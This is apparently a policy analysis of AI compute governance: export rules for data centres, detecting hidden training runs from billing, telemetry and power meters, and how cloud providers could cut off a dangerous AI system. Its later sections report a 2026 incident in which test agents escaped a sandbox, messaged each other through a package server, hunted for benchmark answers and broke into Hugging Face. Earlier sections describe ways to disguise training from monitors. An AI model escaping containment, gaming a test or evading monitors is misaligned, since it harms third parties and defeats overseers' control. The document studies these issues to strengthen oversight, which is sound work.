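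A year later Heim and colleagues described four roles a cloud provider could play in governing AI. It could secure AI models and data centres against theft and attack, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify that customers are doing what they claim, and enforce rules by limiting or withdrawing access. BIS's rule relies most on record keeping and enforcement. Operators must know who owns their tenants and how much compute restricted companies receive, and refuse or limit those that have no licence.

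The rule involves little verification, mainly where an operator or seller must establish that a tenant runs only a recommender system or is not training for somebody else. It also does little for security. When BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, it removed a control on exporting the *weights* of advanced AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. The practical loss is small because BIS never enforced that rule, but a restricted company that obtains the weights of a finished model can skip the expensive training that the new limit is supposed to prevent.

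In January 2024 Commerce proposed a cloud identification rule closer to Egan and Heim's scheme. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The rule would have covered foreign customers renting chips inside the United States. Commerce had not finished it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that the training reports were based on. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, and it is unclear whether Commerce still intends to require them.

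In January 2026, BIS made customer checks a condition of licensed chip sales to China. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the checks are meant to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS thus relied on companies such as Alibaba to keep other Chinese users off the chips several months before it required comparable checks from data centres in Singapore.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). The bill would put control of remote access on a firmer legal basis by extending BIS's powers to the use of controlled technology through the cloud. It had not become law when WilmerHale described it on 18 November, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early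 January 2027.

BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, but then issued its rule without that power. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS's authority to require a licence before a company ships a chip is fairly secure. Its authority to require one when a Malaysian operator accepts a new tenant for chips already in its racks is easier to challenge, because that looks much like regulating a service, which BIS had long advised was outside its rules. If a court struck down that requirement, BIS could still question sellers at the next delivery, but it would lose its clearest means of controlling changes of use between deliveries.

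### Costs, confidentiality and American data centres

The rule began to affect data centres before BIS had decided many licences. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 25 November that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders. The projects were to serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg found no cancelled deals, so the main effect may be delay.

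Banks could become useful controllers. Katten advises them to check export compliance before lending and to treat violations as grounds for default. A bank examines a borrower's main contracts and monitors the borrower for years, so it may learn about a new tenant sooner than a chip seller does. But a bank's goal is to get its money back, so it might prefer to keep quiet about a violation that would make its borrower insolvent.

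Malaysia has a lot at stake. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35.2 per cent of its approved investments in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). Industry sources told the newspaper that some data centres are less exposed because they serve social media and online shopping. But honest operators will bear costs even without Chinese tenants, because they must check ownership well enough to satisfy a supplier that is legally at risk if the operator gets this wrong.

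Customers may object to who receives the information. The identities of a data centre's tenants are often trade secrets, and the rule encourages the data centre to disclose facts about them to a chip seller or server maker that may also supply its rivals. Tan wants a secure and confidential channel through which authorities can identify the affected data centres without exposing commercial information. An operator could then report directly to a government, which could tell the seller only whether it may ship. This would protect tenants better and remove one of the points where information can be lost, but someone would have to run the channel, and BIS is short of staff.

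The rule does not cover chips inside the United States. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* in the National Law Review, section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in an American data centre has not been exported. The rule therefore does not prevent a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia, although other laws might. It also does not require anyone to check on an American developer that rents a million chips in Texas. California imposes duties on the developer, but the cloud provider need not know whether the developer meets them.

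## A training run that no overseer knows about

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s in Texas and says they all run its chatbot. In fact, it uses about a third of them for 90 days to train a new AI model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and it tells no authority. It might rent the chips from a cloud provider or own the data centre. This invented case helps show what each party could learn about such a run and who would have to pass that on.

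### Who has to report

The run would pass the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after nine days. If the developer offers the model in Europe, the AI Act requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. California's SB 53, which applies above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, requires safety frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries but does not require anyone to announce a training run. New York's RAISE Act will put similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

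All these duties fall on developers, and none of the three laws requires a cloud provider, chipmaker or power company to report a customer's training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

Until January 2025, a US executive order went a little further and required infrastructure providers to report clusters that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had fast enough networks. The Texas cluster performs 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> at 16-bit precision, so it would have fallen just short by that measure. Even if the provider had reported it, the government would have learned that the cluster existed, but not what it was training.

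### What each party could see

| Party | What it could observe | Why it might not raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Notifications and published reports | It hears only from developers that report |
| Developer's safety staff | Plans, requests for chips, test results | Managers may keep the run from them, or they may fear for their jobs |
| Cloud provider | Chips rented, hours, power use, network traffic | It has no duty to look, and a developer that owns its cluster has no outside provider |
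| Chipmaker | Chips sold, and how heavily they are used if the operator installs reporting software | It cannot tell how much work went into one model |
| Power company | Total electricity use | Chips that serve a chatbot also use a lot of electricity |

The safety staff are the most likely to know, since a large training run involves many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes and interviews among six ways to check what developers do. Neither needs new technology, so governments could start both soon. Their success depends on how many employees know about the run and how loyal those employees are to the company.

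The chipmaker is in a weaker position to detect such a run. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) warns that current chips provide few measurements an outsider can trust, and that a skilled owner can modify them. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and they do not resist tampering. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant governance features, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

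The power company would learn little from the cluster's electricity bills. The cluster needs about 166 megawatts with cooling, based on the figures used earlier for Super Micro's customer, and that total may not change much when a third of the chips switch from answering questions to training.

The cloud provider is only a resource for this hazard under the test used earlier for suppliers. It has useful feedback and could cut off the developer, but no law gives it the goal of finding unreported runs. An arrow labeled "usage records" from the cloud provider to the regulator would represent a proposal rather than an existing channel.

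### From billing records to an estimate of compute

To put that arrow into practice, a cloud provider would start with its billing data. It would multiply the number of chips each customer rents by their top speed and the rental time to find the most compute the customer could have used. It could ignore every customer whose total is below the legal threshold. Heim and colleagues consider billing data very hard for a customer to falsify, because the provider creates it. This check would flag the Texas developer, but it would also flag an honest company that rented as many chips to run a chatbot.

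The next step is *workload classification*, or working out what kind of job the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider collect examples of known jobs on each type of cluster, find features that distinguish them, and ask large customers to declare what they are running. The provider can then compare each declaration with the measurements and follow up any mismatch. The researchers expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet.

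Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well this works when a customer tries to hide training. They recorded nine readings that a monitor can take from Nvidia chips every second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs of training, chatbots and unrelated work such as video processing. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds it had not been trained on.

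Even at the better figure, the classifier would raise many false alarms. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other jobs. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are training runs, it will flag 99 of them along with 303 other jobs, so only about a quarter of its alarms will be correct. A provider can reduce the problem by checking only its largest customers. Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with at most eight chips, so their results may not hold for a cluster of thousands.

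*Compute accounting* measures how much work the chips did. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a data centre would have to keep a register of what its chips did, let a verifier check the entries, and then show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. To check an entry, the verifier could repeat part of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results.

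### How many chip-hours the verifier must check

At 40 per cent of top speed, the Texas cluster can perform

100,000 × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

in 90 days. The last two numbers are the days and the seconds in a day. This uses 216 million chip-hours. A verifier can rule out a run if the chip-hours it has not accounted for are too few to complete one.

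| Hidden run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the cluster's total | Share the verifier must account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 16-bit | 70 million | 32% | More than 68% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 8-bit | 35 million | 16% | More than 84% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 16-bit | 7 million | 3.2% | More than 97% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 8-bit | 3.5 million | 1.6% | More than 98% |

A verifier could be wrong about a tenth of the chip-hours and still rule out a run at the Californian threshold, if it had accounted for the rest. The European threshold leaves almost no room for error, because if the classifier wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the cluster's ordinary work, the false alarms would cover about as many chip-hours as the run itself. A run of a given size also takes up a smaller share of a larger cluster. In a cluster of a million H100s, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need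 only about 3 per cent of the chip-hours.

Electricity seems a natural way to check the total, since every operation uses energy and an inspector could install a meter that the operator does not control. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much work could remain hidden from such a meter. Their limit from energy is

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

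The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, the energy for one 16-bit operation varied by a factor of two, mostly depending on the values the chip was multiplying. A verifier who knows only the total energy must allow for this whole range.

In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work of 1.16 times the chip's maximum output in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.) Under the strictest additional conditions, including the ability to rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. If the same fractions held for the Texas cluster, which could perform 7.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days at top speed, the lower limit would still allow 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> hidden operations. The verifier could rule out a hidden run at the Californian threshold but not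 at the European one. This estimate is rough because the measurements come from single A100s.

### Detecting training from a power meter

The same researchers get much better results from the pattern of power use than from the total. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then pause to exchange results. Their power use drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions handle a changing mix of requests, so their power use normally has no steady rhythm.

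*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how a verifier could find this rhythm with one meter on a whole facility. Slow chips, heat and congested network links change the pace during a run, so a test for one fixed frequency would soon lose it. The researchers adapted a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research:

1. The meter records five minutes of power use, and a program divides the record into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
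2. For each frame, the program measures how strong every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second is, compared with the typical strength in that frame.
3. It picks one frequency in each frame to form a path. A path gains points for strong frequencies and loses points for jumps between frames.
4. It averages the score of the best path over the frames, and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold that only 1 per cent of records without the main training run would reach.

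They had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility, so they simulated one. To simulate training, they used a model that other researchers had built from published measurements to study power grid stability. They designed the model of chatbot work themselves. One main job took 90 per cent of the computing power, while eight smaller training jobs ran in the background.

When the simulated operator did not try to hide, the method detected at least 96 per cent of main training runs from a single five-minute record, however much the pace varied. The detection rate of a simpler test, which looks for a fixed frequency, fell from 98 per cent to 23 per cent when the pace varied moderately. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. A power company's billing meter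 typically averages over many minutes, so it would be useless for this.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per record, an innocent facility would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 records. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive records before raising an alarm. They set the false-alarm rate for a whole period of observation at 0.1 per cent, and their test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

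They then tried eight general ways of disguising a run, at a total of 46 settings. In 43 of these, the tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of the records. Only making the training work itself very irregular hid a large share of the records, up to 73 per cent in its strongest form. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the rest.

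This disguise made the model learn less from the same data, though it did not slow the chips. In a small experiment, the operator needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result, or 81 per cent more after tuning the training settings. Another version needed 267 per cent more, and the test detected every run that used it, each within six hours. A competent operator would choose the version that needs less compute, so the penalty is closer to a doubling of compute than to a 267 per cent increase.

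A doubling would still make the verifier's accounting easier. To match a model honestly trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the Texas developer would need about 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 63 per cent of the cluster's chip-hours. The verifier could rule that out by accounting for more than 37 per cent of them. The meter and the register therefore work better together, because a disguise that gets past the meter leaves a larger gap in the register.

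### What the simulation cannot establish

The simulation cannot show how often the method would wrongly flag an operator, because its false-alarm rates depend on the researchers' own model of chatbot work. Some real workloads other than training, such as bulk document processing, also use power rhythmically, and a single A100's power management produced a slow oscillation of its own. A verifier could set a threshold based on a facility's ordinary power use, but would need to know that no training was happening during the measurement.

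The method also cannot identify a run as illegal, because it detects only a rhythm. A facility with permission for small training runs would set it off too, and the tracker cannot measure how large a run is. Kimpson and colleagues tested training that used as little as 20 per cent of the facility's computing power. Their tests cover the developer in Texas, but not a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP spread over 90 days on about 3 per cent of the chips.

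Batteries that smooth a data centre's power use could flatten the signal, even if the operator installed them to protect the grid. The verifier could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips. The study does not cover training in which the chips don't all work in step. The estimate of the learning penalty comes from a model with only 30 million weights, trained on one chip, and nobody knows whether the penalty would be as large for a frontier model.

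Sensors closer to the chips could avoid some of these problems. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power of one H200 chip ten million times a second and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training. A detector that had not been trained on the disguise still caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of them. But fitting such sensors beside 100,000 chips would be a much larger job than installing one meter.

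### Developers that own their clusters

If the Texas developer owns its data centre, it also controls the records, and it has something to hide. Rahman and Tajdari consider such an owner harder to monitor than a cloud tenant because the owner controls all the software. Their classifier would work only if the chips themselves stopped the owner from switching off or faking the readings.

The same problem can arise when the cloud provider and the developer are separate companies. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer has unusually strong reasons to join it in false reporting, since both gain from rapid progress. They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and eventually rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. A control-structure model should therefore show who owns the cloud, because drawing the provider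 and developer only as two boxes with an arrow between them would suggest an independent check where there may be none.

The chip seller matters more in this case, because its records may be the best independent evidence of how many chips the developer has. Without that number, a verifier cannot calculate what share of the developer's chip-hours it has accounted for. Because so few companies make the chips, Scher and Thiergart want verifiers to track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. This would require extending to domestic buyers the location checks and inspections that smugglers have tried to defeat.

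### Runs spread over several providers

A developer could also split its rental among ten providers, just as a restricted company could to stay below BIS's limit. Each provider would see only about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Heim and colleagues propose that providers record both how much compute a customer has used and how fast it is using it, so that they notice a large run before it is complete. Few providers can supply compute on this scale, so they could compare records through a secure system, although competition law might limit what they may share. They would still need customer checks to reveal whether separate customers have the same hidden owner.

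Rahman and Tajdari relay an argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators can detect training runs split across providers, but only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines. One provider that classifies workloads poorly would leave a gap in everyone's records.

Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to make the problem worse, since several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. They suggest limiting the connections between chips instead of trying to interpret the work. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train one model efficiently. An inspector would then have to check the cables and network equipment but would not need access to the developer's code.

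### Thresholds that become outdated

A legal threshold is useful only while it separates risky models from ordinary ones. Ansari notes that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Ansari also cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That would make hidden runs easier to rule out, since the verifier in Texas would have to account for 68 per cent of the chip-hours instead of 97 per cent.

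Better algorithms, however, make a dangerous run easier to hide because it needs less compute. DeepSeek-V3's reported chip-hours, for example, come to less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40 per cent of top speed, even with 8-bit arithmetic. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a dangerous ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over three years. Hiding the run in the Texas cluster would then take 3 per cent of the chip-hours instead of a third. Regulators would want to raise the threshold to spare ordinary developers, but they would have to lower it to catch the dangerous run.

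Baker and colleagues concede that verification probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely. They want governments to use it to monitor the most capable models, so that people can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities become cheap to acquire. If preparing defences took longer, governments could limit the manufacture of AI chips, at a high cost, which would make ASML and TSMC relevant to this hazard too.

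### Confidentiality and blame

Heim and colleagues say that cloud providers normally do not look at customers' code or data, and should not have to. Checking bills and power readings does not require this, but it cannot settle every dispute. If an alarm goes off and the developer says it was processing documents in bulk, the verifier may need to examine the code.

Baker and colleagues propose a small computer cluster whose security both sides have checked. The developer's code and data would go in, and only a verdict on compliance would come out. Many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent. Physical sensors can also reveal private information, since researchers have worked out the design of AI models from the magnetic fields around chips. A slow meter on the whole building should reveal less than a fast sensor on each chip,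 which is another reason to prefer the meter where it is good enough.

Who receives the information also matters. European courts have twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could report a European customer to that customer's government, which would then share some of the information with the US government.

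If a run goes unreported, a regulator must decide whether to blame the tenant or the provider. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a provider's failure to report as a sign of complicity, because the provider is better placed than an outside inspector to notice a violation. That is reasonable if the provider never checked who was renting 30,000 chips, but it would be unfair to a provider that ran a good classifier and missed a disguised run, since even Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gets many of the hardest cases wrong. A law could instead require providers to keep specific records and carry out specific checks, and punish those that don't.

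## Whether a cloud provider could stop a dangerous AI system

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began to contain them 12 days after they reached the internet. A cloud provider might have been able to cut them off sooner, but only if it had known something was wrong and been willing to act against a very large customer.

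### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The agents got out through Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages, and also used it to leave one another messages.

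The agents wanted the answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team sees some of this, but the leaders who later handle the incident do not grasp its importance |
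| 27 June | A security tool reports that something is scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff trace it to the test and decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over Artifactory | It takes Artifactory offline and rebuilds it |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents are soon back on the internet | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the intruders |
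| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in | OpenAI stops the test and tells Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives | It finds and stops the last copy in use on 29 July |

OpenAI had useful feedback 23 days before it contained the agents, but its staff misinterpreted it. Its process model was still wrong on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

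According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts spotted the attack. The company closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, all without knowing whose AI model was behind it.

### What the compute providers could see

*The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) names one compute provider in the story, the New York cloud company Modal. From 9 July, the agents launched part of the attack from an application that one of Modal's customers had left open to the internet. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the customer had designed the application to run code from anyone and that Modal's own platform was never compromised. It does not mention Modal noticing or stopping the agents.

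Modal could have shut down the application, but it had little reason to, because the application was running a stranger's code, as it was designed to do. Shutting it down would also have had limited effect, because the agents had other ways to relay their traffic, including a website that takes screenshots of other websites.

The provider of OpenAI's own cloud was better placed. On 19 July the agents took control of a research cluster on a managed cloud service and obtained credentials for the systems that store OpenAI's passwords and manage permissions. They then created public entry points that could have exposed internal machines to the internet. A cloud provider's systems carry out such changes, so the provider normally has a record of them. But these changes would have looked to the provider like a customer with valid credentials rearranging its own account, which customers do routinely.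 OpenAI's description of its response does not name the provider or mention an alert from it.

This episode is the best argument for giving providers a role in stopping an AI system. Agents with a developer's administrator credentials may be able to undo any containment measure the developer takes from inside its own account. But those credentials don't let them unplug a cable in the provider's building or change the provider's own network. OpenAI concludes that security controls should be independent of one another, and a control run by another company is more independent than most.

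The cloud provider would still need better feedback, and victims could supply some of it. When OpenAI and Hugging Face shared their findings on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Cloud providers already have staff who handle complaints about attacks from their networks. If a victim sent them a clue like that server name, they could ask the customer about it the same day. In July the complaint might have gone to Modal first, because the agents worked through an application belonging to one of Modal's customers. Modal would then have had to trace the traffic back to OpenAI.

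### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI has since stopped some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of new models for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

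The second pause followed a smaller escape on 20 September. A model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog and found a way to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic stop staff expected did not happen. OpenAI halted training and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days.

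In June the staff had an alert and chose not to act, whereas in September they had both an alert and a reviewer within 18 minutes, but the actuator failed. A cloud provider could help with failures like September's without making any judgement about AI safety. If the developer's own stop command doesn't work, an authorised person could ask the provider to act as the developer's actuator and cut power or network access to particular machines. The two companies would have to agree beforehand how to confirm such a request, since agents with stolen credentials might forge an order to restart the machines.

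Both pauses were OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal group of safety leaders may review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The technical report includes a promise to clarify who may pause or end dangerous activity. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents do not name who holds this authority.

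### Four ways to cut off compute

Heim and colleagues write that a compute provider could disable an uncontrollable AI system, such as one that spreads like a computer worm. The provider could do this in several ways, which have very different side effects.

| Control action | Effect on the July agents | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle: give the customer fewer or slower chips | Small, because breaking into a server takes few chips | Every job in the account slows down |
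| Isolate: block a cluster's connections to the outside | The agents keep running but cannot reach Hugging Face | Small, if the cluster does only research |
| Suspend the account | The agents stop | Anything else in the account stops too, possibly including ChatGPT |
| Refuse new capacity | None for months | The developer grows more slowly |

Isolation would have suited the July incident best. The agents did their reasoning on OpenAI's machines and used other companies' services only to relay commands. Cutting the connection would have ended their control of the attack, but programs they had already planted on Hugging Face's servers could have kept running for a while. Isolation also preserves evidence that switching off machines may destroy.

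It is cheap as well. Suppose a cluster of 30,000 H100s rents for $2.50 per chip-hour, which is an assumption. An hour of isolation then wastes at most $75,000. If an escape would do $10 million of damage and isolation would prevent it, the provider should isolate the cluster whenever the probability of an escape exceeds

75,000 ÷ (75,000 + 10,000,000) ≈ 0.7 per cent

OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for itself. It expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The same calculation gives a very different result for suspending a whole account, because a mistake might leave millions of people without service for a day.

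None of the four actions would stop an AI system that had copied its weights to another company's machines. The provider would have to find out where the copy was running and persuade that company to act too. Large developers also rent from several clouds, so a developer could try to keep a suspended model running by moving it to another one. OpenAI, for example, has signed contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon.

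### What the contracts allow

The standard terms of large cloud providers already let them suspend customers quickly. Amazon can suspend customers immediately upon notifying them if their use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party. Google can suspend a customer immediately to protect its network or its other customers, and otherwise usually allows 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage policy. Microsoft promises to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary, and to give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately.

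Amazon's wording would cover a cluster that was attacking Hugging Face. But these clauses concern security, the law and the provider's liability, so they fit less well when an AI system is deceiving its developer inside its own cluster and has not yet affected anyone else. The largest developers also negotiate their own contracts, most of which are secret, and can bargain for more notice than a small customer gets.

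Microsoft cut off a state customer's access to some of its services in 2025. On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company commissioned an outside review on 15 August, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had ended the unit's access to some storage and AI services. He said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records without looking at the customer's data.

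The case is good evidence that a large cloud provider will act against an important customer, and that it can withdraw particular services while leaving the rest running. It is much weaker evidence that a provider could handle an emergency. The feedback came from journalists, after an earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft then took 50 days to decide, whereas the agents were inside Hugging Face for about three. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first article, though moving a training run that needs tens of thousands of linked chips would be much harder.

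### A duty that California nearly created

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers. The requirement applied to clusters that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, about as many as 100,000 H100s perform with 16-bit numbers. When a customer rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to check the customer's identity, keep records, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run its models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

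In STPA terms, the cluster provision required the operator to have an actuator, the means to shut a customer down, but did not specify when to use it or who could order its use. An operator could have complied fully and still left an attack running while it waited for instructions.

The main later laws on frontier AI have no equivalent. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their duties on developers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order the provider of a general-purpose AI model, but not the cloud company hosting it, to restrict or withdraw the model. The November 2026 export rule can force a data centre to stop serving a tenant without a licence, but this depends on where the tenant or its parent has its headquarters, not on what its AI models are doing.

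### How a suspension can go wrong

The table applies STPA's four types of unsafe control action to "suspend compute" and includes two versions of a wrong suspension. The last column gives the closest real event, usually one in which a different company had the power to act.

| How the suspension is unsafe | Loss scenario | A similar event |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | Agents attack other companies from a rented cluster. The provider sees odd traffic, takes it for an authorised security test and accepts the customer's assurance that all is well. | In June 2026 OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a test and let the test continue. |
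| It is wrong: it hits a hospital | To stop one research model, the provider suspends a developer's whole account. A hospital's system for reading scans uses another model in that account and fails overnight. | AI companies' safety filters blocked Hugging Face while it was investigating the attack on itself. |
| It is wrong: it hits a rival | A provider with its own AI models receives a weak complaint about a competitor and suspends it just before a product launch. | In 2025 Anthropic cut back the coding company Windsurf's access to its models amid reports that OpenAI would buy it. |
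| It comes too late | The provider's engineers want to act, but its lawyers and sales managers must agree first. The agents steal more credentials in the meantime. | In September 2026 OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a run it had already flagged. |
| It stops too soon | The customer reports that it has fixed the flaw. The provider restores the connection, and the agents use a second flaw that nobody had looked for. | OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July 2026, and agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. |

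Hugging Face had trouble with the filters even though nobody made an obvious mistake. Its staff had to submit large amounts of real attack code for analysis, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A hospital whose scan reader failed at night could not replace it so easily. Developers could reduce the risk of such an outage by keeping research and customer services in separate accounts, and by telling the provider which accounts emergency services depend on.

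Lifting a suspension safely is hard because the customer is inclined to believe that its own repairs worked. After the July incident, OpenAI kept a few of its research systems' outside connections, for services such as logging. It later set its own AI agents to attack them, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes its finding that almost all of these services had weaknesses that gave the agents some internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI may have fixed these before it resumed training, but a provider should still want someone other than the customer to run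 such a test before it restores a connection.

### Allocation as a slower control

A supplier that would never suspend a customer can still decide how many chips that customer gets next year. This doesn't affect an AI system that is already running, but it does affect what the developer can train later. If rivals keep doubling their compute every six months, as they have recently, a developer that starts with the same amount and receives no new chips for a year will end up with about a quarter of their compute.

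Suppliers could attach safety conditions to new capacity. A cloud provider might deliver a large order in stages, releasing each stage only after the developer has separated its research network from the internet, agreed on an emergency contact and reported any AI escapes since the last delivery. The provider could check most of this without seeing the developer's code. A developer that disliked the terms could switch to another provider, so the conditions would work better if they came from Nvidia or from a law that bound every provider.

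Today the conditions are usually commercial. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

Large commitments like this may also make it costlier to pause. At the rent assumed above, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for two weeks costs about $84 million. A developer can recover part of this by using the chips to serve customers, but not if the problem is in the cluster itself. A provider could ease the financial pressure by letting the developer postpone payments during a safety pause, or by renting the idle chips to someone else. This would make it easier for developers to pause voluntarily, as OpenAI did both times.

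### Suppliers that own part of their customers

After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, according to court documents from 2025. Nvidia has invested in several developers that use its chips.

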